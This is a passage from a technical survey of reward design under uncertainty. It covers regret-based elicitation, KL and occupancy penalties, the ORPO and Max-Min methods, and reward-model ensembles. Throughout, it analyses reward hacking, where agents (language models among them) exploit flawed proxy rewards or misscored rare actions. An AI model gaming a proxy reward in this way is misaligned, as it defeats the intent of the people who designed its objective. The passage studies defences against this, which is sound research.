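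The robot avoids anything unfamiliar, whether good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold as well as lava. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

Later work has mostly tried to get more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each environment and combines these objectives, treating each as a separate piece of evidence. This made the designer's work easier and improved the results.

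*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) addresses the problem that a stated objective reveals only which behaviour is best in training. In the paper's example, Alice's shopping agent correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she never notices that she forgot to penalise overnight flights. With the paper's method, she chooses between two objectives, one of which would buy a $6 overnight flight and the other an $8 daytime one. Her choice reveals what she thinks of flying overnight, even though she wants neither flight. In simulations, having users choose from small sets of random objectives worked better in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five questions, and selecting the questions for their expected information worked better still. However, the simulated users answered exactly as the method assumed, and real users may not.

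### Asking about the costs that matter

Regan and Boutilier ask the user about the rewards directly, using bound queries of the form "Is $r(s,a)$ at least $b$?" Here $b$ is the midpoint of the current interval for that reward, so either answer halves the interval. A user who finds the number hard to judge can instead compare a certain outcome with a gamble.

For the courier with $w$ between 0.8 and 1.2, the question to ask is whether $w$ is at least 1. If it is, route C is best throughout the remaining range, and if not, route A is. Either answer reduces the minimax regret from 0.6 hours to zero, although $w$ could still be anywhere in an interval of width 0.2.

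With many unknown rewards, the system has to choose which one to ask about. The simplest rule picks the widest interval. Regan and Boutilier's better rule also considers whether the reward affects the decision. It uses the occupancy measure $d$ of the current minimax regret policy and the occupancy measure $g$ of the rival policy that causes its largest regret. If $\ell(s,a)$ is the width of the interval, the system asks about the pair with the largest value of

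$$\max\{d(s,a),\,g(s,a)\}\;\ell(s,a)$$

A reward at a pair that neither policy visits does not affect the current maximum regret, so asking about it is unlikely to help.

Regan and Boutilier tested the rules on 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. The better rule reduced the maximum regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, and found a nearly optimal policy after fewer than 50. It required no questions about most of the rewards and as many as eight about a few. At the end, the intervals still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty in these problems was harmless. The simpler rule had reduced the total width to 15.6 per cent but lowered regret more slowly.

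On a two-server computing problem, regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the 900 state-action pairs. When the system chose its questions using the worst-case policy, the questions covered 68 per cent of the pairs and lowered regret more slowly.

Regan and Boutilier, in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, apply the method to a system that helps people with dementia wash their hands. The system can wait, give prompts of increasing strength or call a caregiver, and only a caregiver can judge how bad a delay or an intrusive prompt is. With 12 unknown numbers, about 12 questions reduced the bound on regret to a fifth of its initial value, and about 60 were enough to find the optimal policy. To keep each calculation under a second, the system stored fewer than 5 per cent of the policies that could be best. It had to replace those that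 the answers ruled out, because the bound stopped improving at about 18 per cent when it kept the original list.

The rewards in that system are a sum of separate terms for progress, delay and prompting, so only a few numbers are unknown. Regan and Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions for Markov Decision Processes*, develop rules for choosing which questions to ask about such sums.

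A lower maximum regret doesn't always mean that the user is better off. *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Benavent and Zanuttini, 2018) compared bound queries with advice about the best action in a particular state. Over ten rounds on random problems, bound queries were much better at reducing the largest regret over the set, but advice was much better at reducing the regret under the user's actual rewards. A designer who needs a guarantee should therefore ask about bounds, while one who wants a good policy quickly may do better to ask for advice.

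All these experiments used simulated users who never made mistakes. A wrong answer to a bound query permanently removes the true cost model from the set. If each answer had a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, 60 answers would include at least one mistake about 70 per cent of the time. A late mistake leaves the true value only slightly outside its interval, because the intervals are narrow by then, but an early one can leave it outside by almost half the width of the original interval. Regan and Boutilier suggest allowing for noisy answers in future work.

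### Costs that no model in the set contains

Suppose a policy has a maximum regret of $\delta$ over the set, but the true reward $r^*$ lies outside it. If some model in the set differs from $r^*$ by at most $e$ at every state-action pair, no policy's normalised return differs by more than $e$ between the two, so the true regret is at most $\delta+2e$. For a policy that maximises worst-case return over the set, the true return is at most $e$ below that worst-case value. A set that narrowly misses $r^*$ is therefore still useful. But a forgotten cost can make $e$ very large, and we can't tell how large from the calculation of $\delta$.

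Suppose again that route A passes a hospital, where the noise does harm worth 2 hours, and that the set contains only different values of $w$. The user truthfully answers that $w$ is below 1, so the courier takes A with a maximum regret of zero. If $w$ is 0.9, A really costs 11.4 hours and B costs 9.8, so the regret is 1.6 hours, even though the courier has proved that no policy is better under any cost model in the set.

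Widening the range of $w$ does not fix this. The courier might take A less often, but only to avoid wear, and would return to it if the road past the hospital were smoother.

In principle, a designer could avoid omissions by allowing any reward within wide limits at every state-action pair. Such a set would include the harm from noise even if nobody had thought of it. But if the limits are equally wide everywhere, the worst-case policy is the same as with no uncertainty, and the designer can't use an answer about one street to learn about another. Features solve this by linking the costs of different states, but the designer may leave out a feature that matters. And if the state doesn't record where the hospital is, even the widest set cannot include a cost that depends on its location.

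Bayesian methods have the same weakness, because a cost model with a prior probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that inverse reward design cannot work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their robot had no feature for lava but could still avoid it, because a linear function of its 50 measurements could penalise lava. If the robot had recorded only each square's red, green and blue values, probably no linear function would have represented the true reward well.

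The set doesn't have to describe costs in the user's terms. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior* (2025) shows that it is enough for a linear translation to turn the model's features into the person's, in a way that fits the person's beliefs about what they observe. For instance, a model with separate features for daytime and night-time noise can represent somebody who cares about total noise.

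If the features are badly chosen, worst-case training offers limited help. The uncertainty set in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) depends on an assumed correlation between the proxy and the true reward. The paper acknowledges that a proxy built from arbitrary features may have almost no correlation with what people want. The resulting policy would then probably perform poorly, however robust it was. A designer can still use the method's worst-case rewards to see which existing features are vulnerable.

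Questions can reveal a missing cost only if some answer would contradict every model in the set. Bound queries about separate intervals can't produce such an answer, because half of the interval remains possible either way. A question about behaviour can, for example if the user says that $w$ is below 1 but still prefers C to A when A passes the hospital, since no value of $w$ explains both answers. A system that assumes noisy answers might treat the second one as an error, so the designer should look for contradictions that recur in the same kind of place.

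Some recent robots ask about costs that people may have neglected to demonstrate. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person who shows a robot how to carry coffee across a table, keeping the cup upright but passing a laptop at varying distances. The robot cannot tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just concentrating on the cup. It therefore looks for features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations, names them, and asks for new demonstrations that take them into account. In a simulation and a user study, this recovered the person's reward better than undirected demonstrations did. But the robot can ask only about features on a list it already has, so it will never ask about distance to the laptop if that feature isn't listed.

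A designer who watches the agent fail can add to the list. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) extends inverse reward design so that the robot proposes environments in which its current objective may be wrong. The designer sees what the robot would do there and revises the objective, adding new features if necessary. In a simplified driving task, the proposed environments tended to be difficult edge cases, and the car's behaviour in new environments improved faster than with the usual trial and error. The robot chooses environments by how much it expects to learn about the weights of features it already has, so it would find a missing feature only by luck. He and Dragan also warn that the robot may still fail in unanticipated ways if the real world differs drastically from every environment available during development.

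## Penalising departures from a trusted policy

A designer can guard against unlisted costs by penalising the agent for departing from the behaviour of people who already allow for them. Suppose human couriers rarely take route A because they know about the hospital. If their habits serve as the reference policy, an agent penalised for departing from it will rarely take A either, even though its objective doesn't include a cost for noise.

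The most common penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let $\pi_0$ be the reference policy. In a single decision, the agent maximises

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,r(a)-\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

where $1/\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. As before, the best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{\beta r(a)}$ and rescales.

Suppose the couriers choose A on 1 per cent of days and C on the rest, while the objective makes A look better by 0.06 hours. Without a penalty, the agent would always take A. With $\beta=10$ it takes A on 1.8 per cent of days, but with the weaker penalty at $\beta=100$ it takes A on 80 per cent. The penalty keeps the agent close to the couriers' choices only if it is strong compared with the apparent gain from A.

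### The penalty as a worst case

Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, show that maximising this penalised reward is the same as optimising for the worst case over a particular set of reward errors. Let $\Delta(a)$ be the amount by which the assumed reward for action $a$ is too high, so that the true reward is $r(a)-\Delta(a)$. The protected set contains every $\Delta$ for which

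$$\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\le 1$$

To see why, take any policy $\pi$ and any $\Delta$ in the set. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}}{\pi(a)}\;\le\;\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e^{\beta\Delta(a)}\;\le\;0$$

Expanding the logarithm on the left and rearranging gives

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,\Delta(a)\;\le\;\frac1\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

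The left-hand side is the reward the policy loses to the errors, and the right-hand side is the penalty. The two are equal when $\Delta(a)=\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$, which belongs to the set because the sum that defines the set then becomes $\sum_a\pi(a)=1$. The penalised reward therefore equals the worst-case reward. In a longer task the same argument applies to each state, with each state's penalty weighted by the time the agent spends there.

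Derman and colleagues described the same penalty using an uncertainty set that changes with the policy. The set here is larger and depends only on the reference policy and $\beta$.

Suppose the reference policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, their assumed rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The best penalised policy takes the first action with probability 0.731 and the second with probability 0.269. The worst errors lower the first reward by 0.38 and raise the second by 0.62. Both true rewards are then 0.62, so the agent has no reason to prefer either action, and this is its guaranteed reward.

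Every error in the set that lowers one reward must raise another. This excludes errors that lower all rewards equally, but those would not change which policy is best. The reduction in reward for an action with reference probability $p$ must be less than $\frac1\beta\log\frac1p$. At $\beta=1$, this limit is 0.69 for an action that the reference policy takes half the time and 9.2 for one that it takes once in 10,000 decisions. The penalty therefore protects the agent most against overstated rewards for actions that the reference policy rarely takes.

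But the logarithm grows slowly, and some errors are much larger than 9.2. For an error outside the set, the guaranteed reward falls by $\frac1\beta\log\sum_a\pi_0(a)e^{\beta\Delta(a)}$. If the proxy overstates the reward of that one-in-10,000 action by 100, the guaranteed reward falls by 90.8 at $\beta=1$ but by 0.29 at $\beta=0.05$.

Brekelmans and colleagues disagree with an earlier analysis by Eysenbach and Levine, who studied an entropy bonus instead of a penalty for leaving a reference policy. If the reference policy chooses uniformly among $n$ actions, the two objectives differ only by the constant $(\log n)/\beta$, so the same policy is best for both. But the constant raises the guaranteed reward, to 1.31 in the example with two actions, and no policy can earn that much from rewards of 1 and 0. The original rewards are therefore outside the protected set, and the worst-case errors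 can only raise rewards.

A stronger entropy bonus increases the promised reward and so shrinks the set. Eysenbach and Levine therefore argued that more regularisation might make a policy less robust. When the guarantee is measured against a reference policy, a stronger penalty enlarges the set instead. Both analyses describe the same agent behaviour but give different guarantees. The version with a reference policy seems more useful, since a designer will want a guarantee that holds at least when the assumed rewards are right.

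### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Few designers could say whether their errors satisfy a condition on the average of $e^{\beta\Delta}$. Laidlaw and colleagues start from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, which is easier to estimate. They call a proxy $r$-correlated if this correlation equals $r > 0$. Since $r$ already stands for the reward, let the correlation be $\kappa$.

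Take the proxy reward at each state-action pair, subtract its average under the reference policy, and divide by its standard deviation there. Call the result $P$, and let $T$ be the true reward after the same treatment. Then

$$\kappa=\sum_{s,a}d^{\text{ref}}(s,a)\,P(s,a)\,T(s,a)$$

A new policy $\pi$ improves on the reference policy by $g=\sum d^\pi P$ on the proxy and by $G=\sum d^\pi T$ on the true reward, both in standard deviations. The designer can measure $g$ but wants to know how low $G$ could be.

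The true reward splits into a part that the proxy captures and a part that it misses:

$$T=\kappa P+\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,N$$

Under the reference policy, $N$ has mean zero and mean square 1, and is uncorrelated with $P$. The first part contributes $\kappa g$ to the true gain, but the second could contribute almost anything, depending on how the new policy behaves.

The policy's departure from the reference policy splits in the same way. Let $D=d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}}-1$, the proportional change in the time spent at each pair. Its mean square under the reference policy is $\chi^2$, and the average of its product with $P$ is $g$. So $D=gP+M$, where $M$ is uncorrelated with $P$ and has a mean square of $\chi^2-g^2$. Since $N$ is also uncorrelated with $P$, only $M$ matters for the missing part:

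$$\sum_{s,a} d^\pi N=\sum_{s,a} d^{\text{ref}}MN\;\ge\;-\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz again, and it is an equality when $N$ is a negative multiple of $M$. The worst true reward is therefore low wherever the agent has increased its visits by more than the proxy's scores explain. The lowest possible true gain is

$$G_{\min}=\kappa g-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* derives this formula with Lagrange multipliers. The designer doesn't need to know the true reward's average or standard deviation, because these values only shift and rescale the result.

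Laidlaw and colleagues had earlier proved a simpler bound:

$$G\;\ge\;\frac1\kappa\left(g-\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\right)$$

This can never exceed the exact worst case. After multiplying both by $\kappa$ and cancelling, the claim becomes

$$\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\;g+\kappa\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}\;\le\;\sqrt{\chi^2}$$

which is Cauchy–Schwarz applied to two pairs of numbers. The squares of $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ and $\kappa$ add up to 1, and those of $g$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$ add up to $\chi^2$. The two sides are equal only when $g=\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and both bounds are then zero. So they guarantee an improvement for exactly the same policies, and disagree only about its size. The table shows this for $\kappa=0.8$.

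| Proxy gain $g$ | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | Earlier bound | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 5 | −3.75 | −3.00 |
| 5 | 13 | −3.50 | −3.20 |

The exact formula doesn't penalise departures that only follow the proxy's scores. Suppose the proxy gives a language model's answers only two scores, good and bad, and rates half of them good. Training raises the share of good answers to 75 per cent but keeps the mix within each group the same. Then $g$ and $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ are both 0.5, the second term vanishes, and at $\kappa=0.9$ the true gain is 0.45 standard deviations. If training instead reached 75 per cent by repeating one good answer that used to appear once in 1,000, $\chi^2$ would be about 63 and the worst case would be a loss of 3.0 standard deviations. The proxy gain is the same, but the true gain now depends heavily on whether the proxy is right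 about that one answer.

### Penalising actions or occupancies

Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the probabilities of actions, while the bounds above use changes in the occupancy measure. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, these are the same. In a longer task, a small change in the probabilities of actions can cause a large change in the occupancy measure.

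Suppose a robot with a discount factor of 0.99 is driving on a road where one wrong turn leaves it stuck for good. At each step on the road, it takes the wrong turn with probability 0.001 under the reference policy and 0.01 under a new policy. The chi-squared divergence between the two policies' action probabilities on the road is only 0.08. But the new policy raises the share of discounted time that the robot spends stuck from 9 to 50 per cent, and the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures is 2.0.

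Laidlaw and colleagues show the same effect in the insulin task. One policy tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step, because insulin costs money. Its actions stay close to the reference policy's, yet the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range. They also prove that, in general, almost all penalties on action probabilities fail to guarantee a minimum true gain.

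They prefer the chi-squared divergence to KL because it penalises unfamiliar behaviour more heavily. If the agent visits a state-action pair 100 times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds about 4.6 to the KL divergence and 99 to the chi-squared divergence.

Their algorithm, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), maximises the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$. The theory suggests setting $\lambda$ to $\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$ times the proxy's standard deviation, so a more accurate proxy needs a weaker penalty. Computing the occupancy measures directly is infeasible in a large task, so ORPO trains a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the agent's behaviour from the reference policy's. The discriminator's output estimates the logarithm of $d^\pi/d^{\text{ref}}$. Training alternates between the discriminator and the agent.

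Each penalty was tested on the five tasks where training on the proxy alone had produced a policy worse than the reference policy. The table gives the median true reward over five runs.

| Penalty on | Traffic (thousands) | COVID-19 | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
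| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | 7.07 | – |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | 9.07 | – |
| State-action pairs, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| State-action pairs, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

In the insulin task, penalising actions left the patient slightly worse off than the reference policy did, whereas penalising occupancies recovered 86 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward. Action penalties also helped little in the COVID-19 task. They worked in the traffic task, where they beat the chi-squared penalty applied only to states. Results with the KL penalty on states varied widely there, with a standard deviation of 22.6 thousand across runs. For the language model, the chi-squared penalty gave a slightly larger gain than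 the usual KL penalty, and its results varied less between runs.

These results show what each penalty can achieve when its strength is well chosen. Laidlaw and colleagues tried several strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not measure. They also found that the occupancy and chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which matters more in practice.

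### Training against the exact worst case

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* trains agents on the exact formula instead of the looser bound, using an algorithm called Max-Min. Max-Min first runs the reference policy to estimate the proxy's average and standard deviation. It then repeatedly runs the current policy, trains the discriminator, estimates $g$ and $\chi^2$, and adjusts the policy to raise $G_{\min}$.

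The researchers also found that ORPO's original code trained the discriminator too little. Its loss in the traffic task stayed at about 1.4, the same as random guessing. With much more training, the loss fell below 0.2. To separate this improvement from the effect of the new formula, they tested ORPO with a fully trained discriminator.

The researchers used the same five tasks, with somewhat different reference scores. The true rewards below are in each task's own units. The worst cases are gains over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward, at the correlation the researchers chose for each task.

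| Task | True reward: reference | True reward: ORPO | True reward: Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Worst case: Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| COVID-19 | −12.01 | −12.84 | −11.01 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Language model | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

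In all five tasks, Max-Min had a better worst case than ORPO and a higher true reward than the reference policy. ORPO earned a higher true reward in three. The extra discriminator training accounts for part of the difference in worst cases, since it alone improved ORPO's worst case for insulin from −27.5 to −8.8. With that training, ORPO's worst case in the tomato task was −1.09, better than Max-Min's.

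But all the worst-case values in the table are negative, while the reference policy's is zero because it has no departures to penalise. Every trained agent therefore does worse than the reference policy on the measure that Max-Min is meant to maximise. In three of the tasks, training started from the reference policy and so lowered this measure. The true rewards did improve, but the theorem did not guarantee that they would.

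The optimisation therefore seems to have fallen well short of the best policy for its own objective. A second comparison, in which the researchers scored their traffic policies at a correlation of 0.9, also suggests this. The policy trained for 0.9 had a worst case of −9,330, while the one trained for 0.3 had −22. If the policy trained for 0.9 had been fully optimised, its worst case would have been at least as high as the other's. The most likely cause is the estimate of $\chi^2$, which a few very rare pairs can dominate. The paper's bound on the error in the estimated ratios shrinks only as $n^{-1/4}$ with the number of samples $n$, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

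The researchers also scored the policies on many plausible rewards, not just the worst one. For traffic and COVID-19, they drew 1,000 sets of feature weights at each of several correlations. Max-Min had the highest average reward and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations. This is better evidence that the method helps, since it doesn't depend on an estimate of the worst case.

### When the true reward depends on known features

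A variant, Linear Max-Min, assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features with no negative weights. The adversary can then choose only the weights, which rules out many far-fetched rewards. The worst case no longer has a simple formula, so the algorithm finds the worst weights numerically at each iteration. The reference policy's behaviour must also be varied enough to distinguish the features.

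The researchers tried this variant only on traffic and COVID-19, because the other tasks had either just one feature or no features that suited the method. It earned true rewards of −675 on traffic and −9.90 on COVID-19, both better than Max-Min. Its worst cases over the proxy's features were positive, at 0.20 and 0.65 standard deviations respectively, so it guaranteed an improvement if the true reward used only those features.

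The true reward in traffic depended on commuting time instead of speed, and for COVID-19 it included a political cost that the proxy left out. The worst cases fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the researchers recomputed them with the true features. In the worst case for COVID-19, political cost had a weight of 0.97, so the policy was most exposed to the cost that its designers had omitted.

Max-Min makes no assumption about features, and its worst cases over weighted sums hardly changed when the features did, staying at −0.06 for traffic and −1.11 for COVID-19. Its COVID-19 policy happened to incur no political cost. Even so, Linear Max-Min's worst case for COVID-19 was better than Max-Min's after the missing feature was restored, so an incomplete list of features can still be worth using.

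### Choosing the correlation

Both methods need a value for the correlation $\kappa$. If a policy improves on the proxy, its worst case gets better as $\kappa$ rises, so a guarantee calculated for a low $\kappa$ also holds for any higher one. In theory, a designer who is unsure of $\kappa$ can therefore choose a low value and lose only some performance.

In practice, low correlations did badly. The researchers trained Max-Min at nine correlations from 0.1 to 0.9 in each of the four tasks other than the language model. In 23 of the 36 cases, the trained policy got a lower true reward than the reference policy. In traffic, only the policies trained at 0.3 and 0.4 beat the reference policy, and for insulin only those trained at 0.7 and above did. A cautious agent should have stayed near the reference policy, so these low rewards are probably another sign of poor optimisation.

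The researchers say they picked the correlation with the best worst-case return for each task: 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for COVID-19, 0.9 for insulin, and 0.4 for both tomatoes and the language model. An advantage of this rule is that it doesn't use the true reward. It is also a little odd, because a higher correlation weakens the adversary and so tends to improve that return.

The correlation chosen for tomatoes, 0.4, doesn't follow the stated rule, because 0.2 gave a higher worst case (−0.72, compared with −1.37). The worst-case figures exclude pairs that the reference policy never visits, and the policy trained at 0.4 spent less time at those pairs than the one trained at 0.2. But counting them would favour 0.4 only if each were worth less than about −300 standard deviations. The policy trained at 0.4 also had the highest true reward of the nine.

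A designer who can obtain the true reward for some of the reference policy's behaviour could estimate $\kappa$ directly. With 100 independent examples and a measured correlation of 0.5, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.34 to 0.63, and the cautious choice would be 0.34.

Such an estimate can miss rare, serious errors, like the earlier faulty pair where the proxy overstates the reward by 100 once in 10,000 steps. If the proxy has a standard deviation of 1 and is right everywhere else, the real correlation is about 0.71. But if the sample misses the pair, the measured correlation is 1. At that value both formulas remove the penalty, leaving the agent free to stay at the faulty pair.

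The paper also suggests minimising the largest regret over all plausible values of $\kappa$, but has not tested this.

### Where the guarantee stops

Both bounds apply only to policies whose state-action pairs are all ones the reference policy also visits. At any other pair, the correlation does not limit how bad the true reward can be. In theory the penalty keeps the agent away from these pairs, because visiting even one makes $\chi^2$ infinite, but in practice the algorithm has to identify them from a limited sample.

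Fully training the discriminator helped with this. In traffic, it halved the share of time ORPO spent at unfamiliar pairs, from 0.04 to 0.02 per cent, and Max-Min spent none there. For COVID-19 and insulin, the discriminator found no unfamiliar pairs under any policy, though the researchers concede that it may have failed to detect them.

Even a few visits to unfamiliar pairs could matter if the reward there is bad enough. In the tomato task, Max-Min spent 0.001 per cent of its time at such pairs, and ORPO with the better discriminator spent 0.003 per cent. That difference would make up for Max-Min's lower score elsewhere only if the unfamiliar pairs were worth less than about −13,500 standard deviations. Neither algorithm provides a way to tell whether a task contains anything that bad.

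A poor reference policy also limits how much an agent can safely gain. Suppose the reference policy chooses at random among 100 actions, and the best of them scores 2.5 standard deviations above average on the proxy. Always taking that action makes $\chi^2$ equal to 99, so the bounds guarantee an improvement only if the correlation is above 0.97. With a less accurate proxy, the agent would have to keep spreading its choices over many mediocre actions to keep the guarantee.

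The COVID-19 task may be an example. The best penalty that Laidlaw and colleagues tried on it recovered only 21 per cent of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, compared with 84 per cent in the traffic task. The reference policy imitated a mixture of real and hand-written responses to the pandemic, and much better responses may look very different from any of them.

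The penalty also preserves the reference policy's mistakes. If human couriers drove past the hospital every day because they didn't know about the noise, the penalty would encourage the agent to do the same.

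## Combining several reward models

Besides using a trusted policy, a designer can check a proxy by combining the scores of several models. These can be separately trained reward models, or cost models sampled from a distribution like the one that inverse reward design produces. If one model overstates the reward for an unfamiliar action, the others may not. How much this helps depends on how the scores are combined. Averaging them, the most obvious rule, does not make the agent more cautious.

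### Why averaging adds no caution

Suppose cost model $r_i$ has probability $p_i$. Because a policy's return is linear in the costs,

$$\sum_i p_i\,U_{r_i}(\pi)=U_{\bar r}(\pi),\qquad \bar r=\sum_i p_i\,r_i$$

An agent that maximises its average return over several reward models behaves exactly as if the mean model were certainly true. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) shows that this also holds during training, because averaging the updates for all the models gives the update for the mean model. Two models that score an answer 101 and −99 have the same effect as two that both score it 1.

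Averaging can still make the scores more accurate. If $K$ models make independent errors of the same typical size, the variance of the average error is $K$ times smaller than that of a single model's error. But an agent trained on the average ignores how far the models disagree.

### A price for pessimism

A cautious rule has to give low scores more weight. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from an adversary who can change the probabilities of the scores but has to pay for doing so. Let $p$ be the designer's distribution over the scores $r$ that one answer might deserve, and $q$ the adversary's. The combined score is

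$$\min_q\ \Big\{\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

Here $\beta$ is the price of each unit of KL divergence. (In the previous section, the strength of the KL penalty was $1/\beta$.) To solve this, let $Z=\mathbb E_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$ and let $q^*$ be the distribution $p\,e^{-r/\beta}/Z$, which shifts probability towards low scores. Substituting the logarithm of $q^*$ into the definition of the divergence gives, for any $q$,

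$$\mathbb E_q[r]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=-\beta\log Z+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$$

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when $q=q^*$. The combined score is therefore

$$-\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

which economists know as the entropic risk measure. If $\beta$ is very large, the adversary can afford no change and the score approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, changes become free and the score approaches the minimum. Expanding the formula in powers of $1/\beta$ gives the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, plus further terms that vanish if the scores follow a normal distribution.

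Suppose eight of ten reward models score an answer 2 and the other two score it −3. The mean is 1, the minimum is −3 and the variance is 4.

| Price $\beta$ | Adversary's weight on the two low models | Entropic score | Mean minus variance$/2\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 97% | −1.42 | −1.00 |
| 0.25 | almost 100% | −2.60 | −7.00 |

At $\beta=0.25$ the adversary moves nearly all the weight to the two low models and incurs a penalty of $0.25\times\log 5=0.40$, so the score is −2.60 rather than −3. The variance rule gives −7, which is below every model's score, so no weighting of the ten models could produce it. At $\beta=1$ the variance rule is too lenient, because the variance doesn't reflect that the outlying scores are all low.

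The variance rule can lower an answer's combined score when one model scores it higher. If all ten models score an answer 2, its combined score is 2. If one model's score then rises to 12, the mean rises to 3 but the variance rises to 9, and at $\beta=1$ the combined score falls to −1.5. The entropic score rises slightly, to 2.11.

Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the variance rule for small ensembles, because these estimate the further terms very poorly. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of 71 per cent with five models. A small ensemble can also miss low scores. If one in five of the models that training might produce would give an answer a low score, an ensemble of five has a 33 per cent chance of including none of them.

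Hahami and colleagues also suggest setting $\beta$ by default to the strength of the KL penalty in training, though they note that the two need not match. A penalty of 0.01 would then multiply the variance by 50. The main experiments with this rule multiplied it by 0.5 or less, and the paper doesn't test the default, so a designer should probably be wary of it.

Accounting for uncertainty doesn't by itself make an agent cautious. Hahami and colleagues show that a common Bayesian treatment of the same problem scores an answer by $+\beta\log\mathbb E_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, so disagreement between the models raises the score. At $\beta=1$, the answer that divides the ten models would score 1.78, well above the mean of their rewards.

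### Averaging over the worst cases

*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) uses a different rule, conditional value at risk. At level $\alpha$, this is the average score over the lowest-scoring models that make up $1-\alpha$ of the probability. For the ten models, it is −3 at $\alpha=0.8$, where only the worst two count, and 0 at $\alpha=0.5$, where the worst five scores are two of −3 and three of 2. It equals the mean at $\alpha=0$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches 1.

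A simpler measure, value at risk, takes only the score at the edge of the worst $1-\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.75$ it would be 2 for the ten models, and it would still be 2 if the two low scores were −3,000. Finding the policy with the best value at risk is also NP-hard. Conditional value at risk avoids both problems, because one can write it as

$$\max_{\sigma}\ \Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i\,\max\{0,\ \sigma-U_{r_i}(\pi)\}\Big)$$

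The best $\sigma$ lies at the edge of the worst cases, and the sum measures how far the returns fall below it. Brown and colleagues maximise $\lambda$ times the average return plus $1-\lambda$ times the conditional value at risk. With one extra variable $z_i$ for each shortfall, this is a linear program over occupancy measures:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \lambda\sum_i p_i\,U_{r_i}(\pi)+(1-\lambda)\Big(\sigma-\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\sum_i p_i z_i\Big)\\
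\text{subject to}\quad & z_i\ge\sigma-U_{r_i}(\pi),\quad z_i\ge 0,\quad d^\pi\in\mathcal D
\end{aligned}$$

This addresses the objection that worst-case optimisation ignores probabilities. When the courier's first price list had only a 10 per cent chance of being right, the worst-case policy still mixed routes A and C, although always taking A was cheaper on average. A courier who minimises the average cost over the worst 20 per cent of the probability always takes A, because half of that 20 per cent belongs to the second list, where A is cheap. The courier mixes the routes only when averaging over less than the worst 15 per cent.

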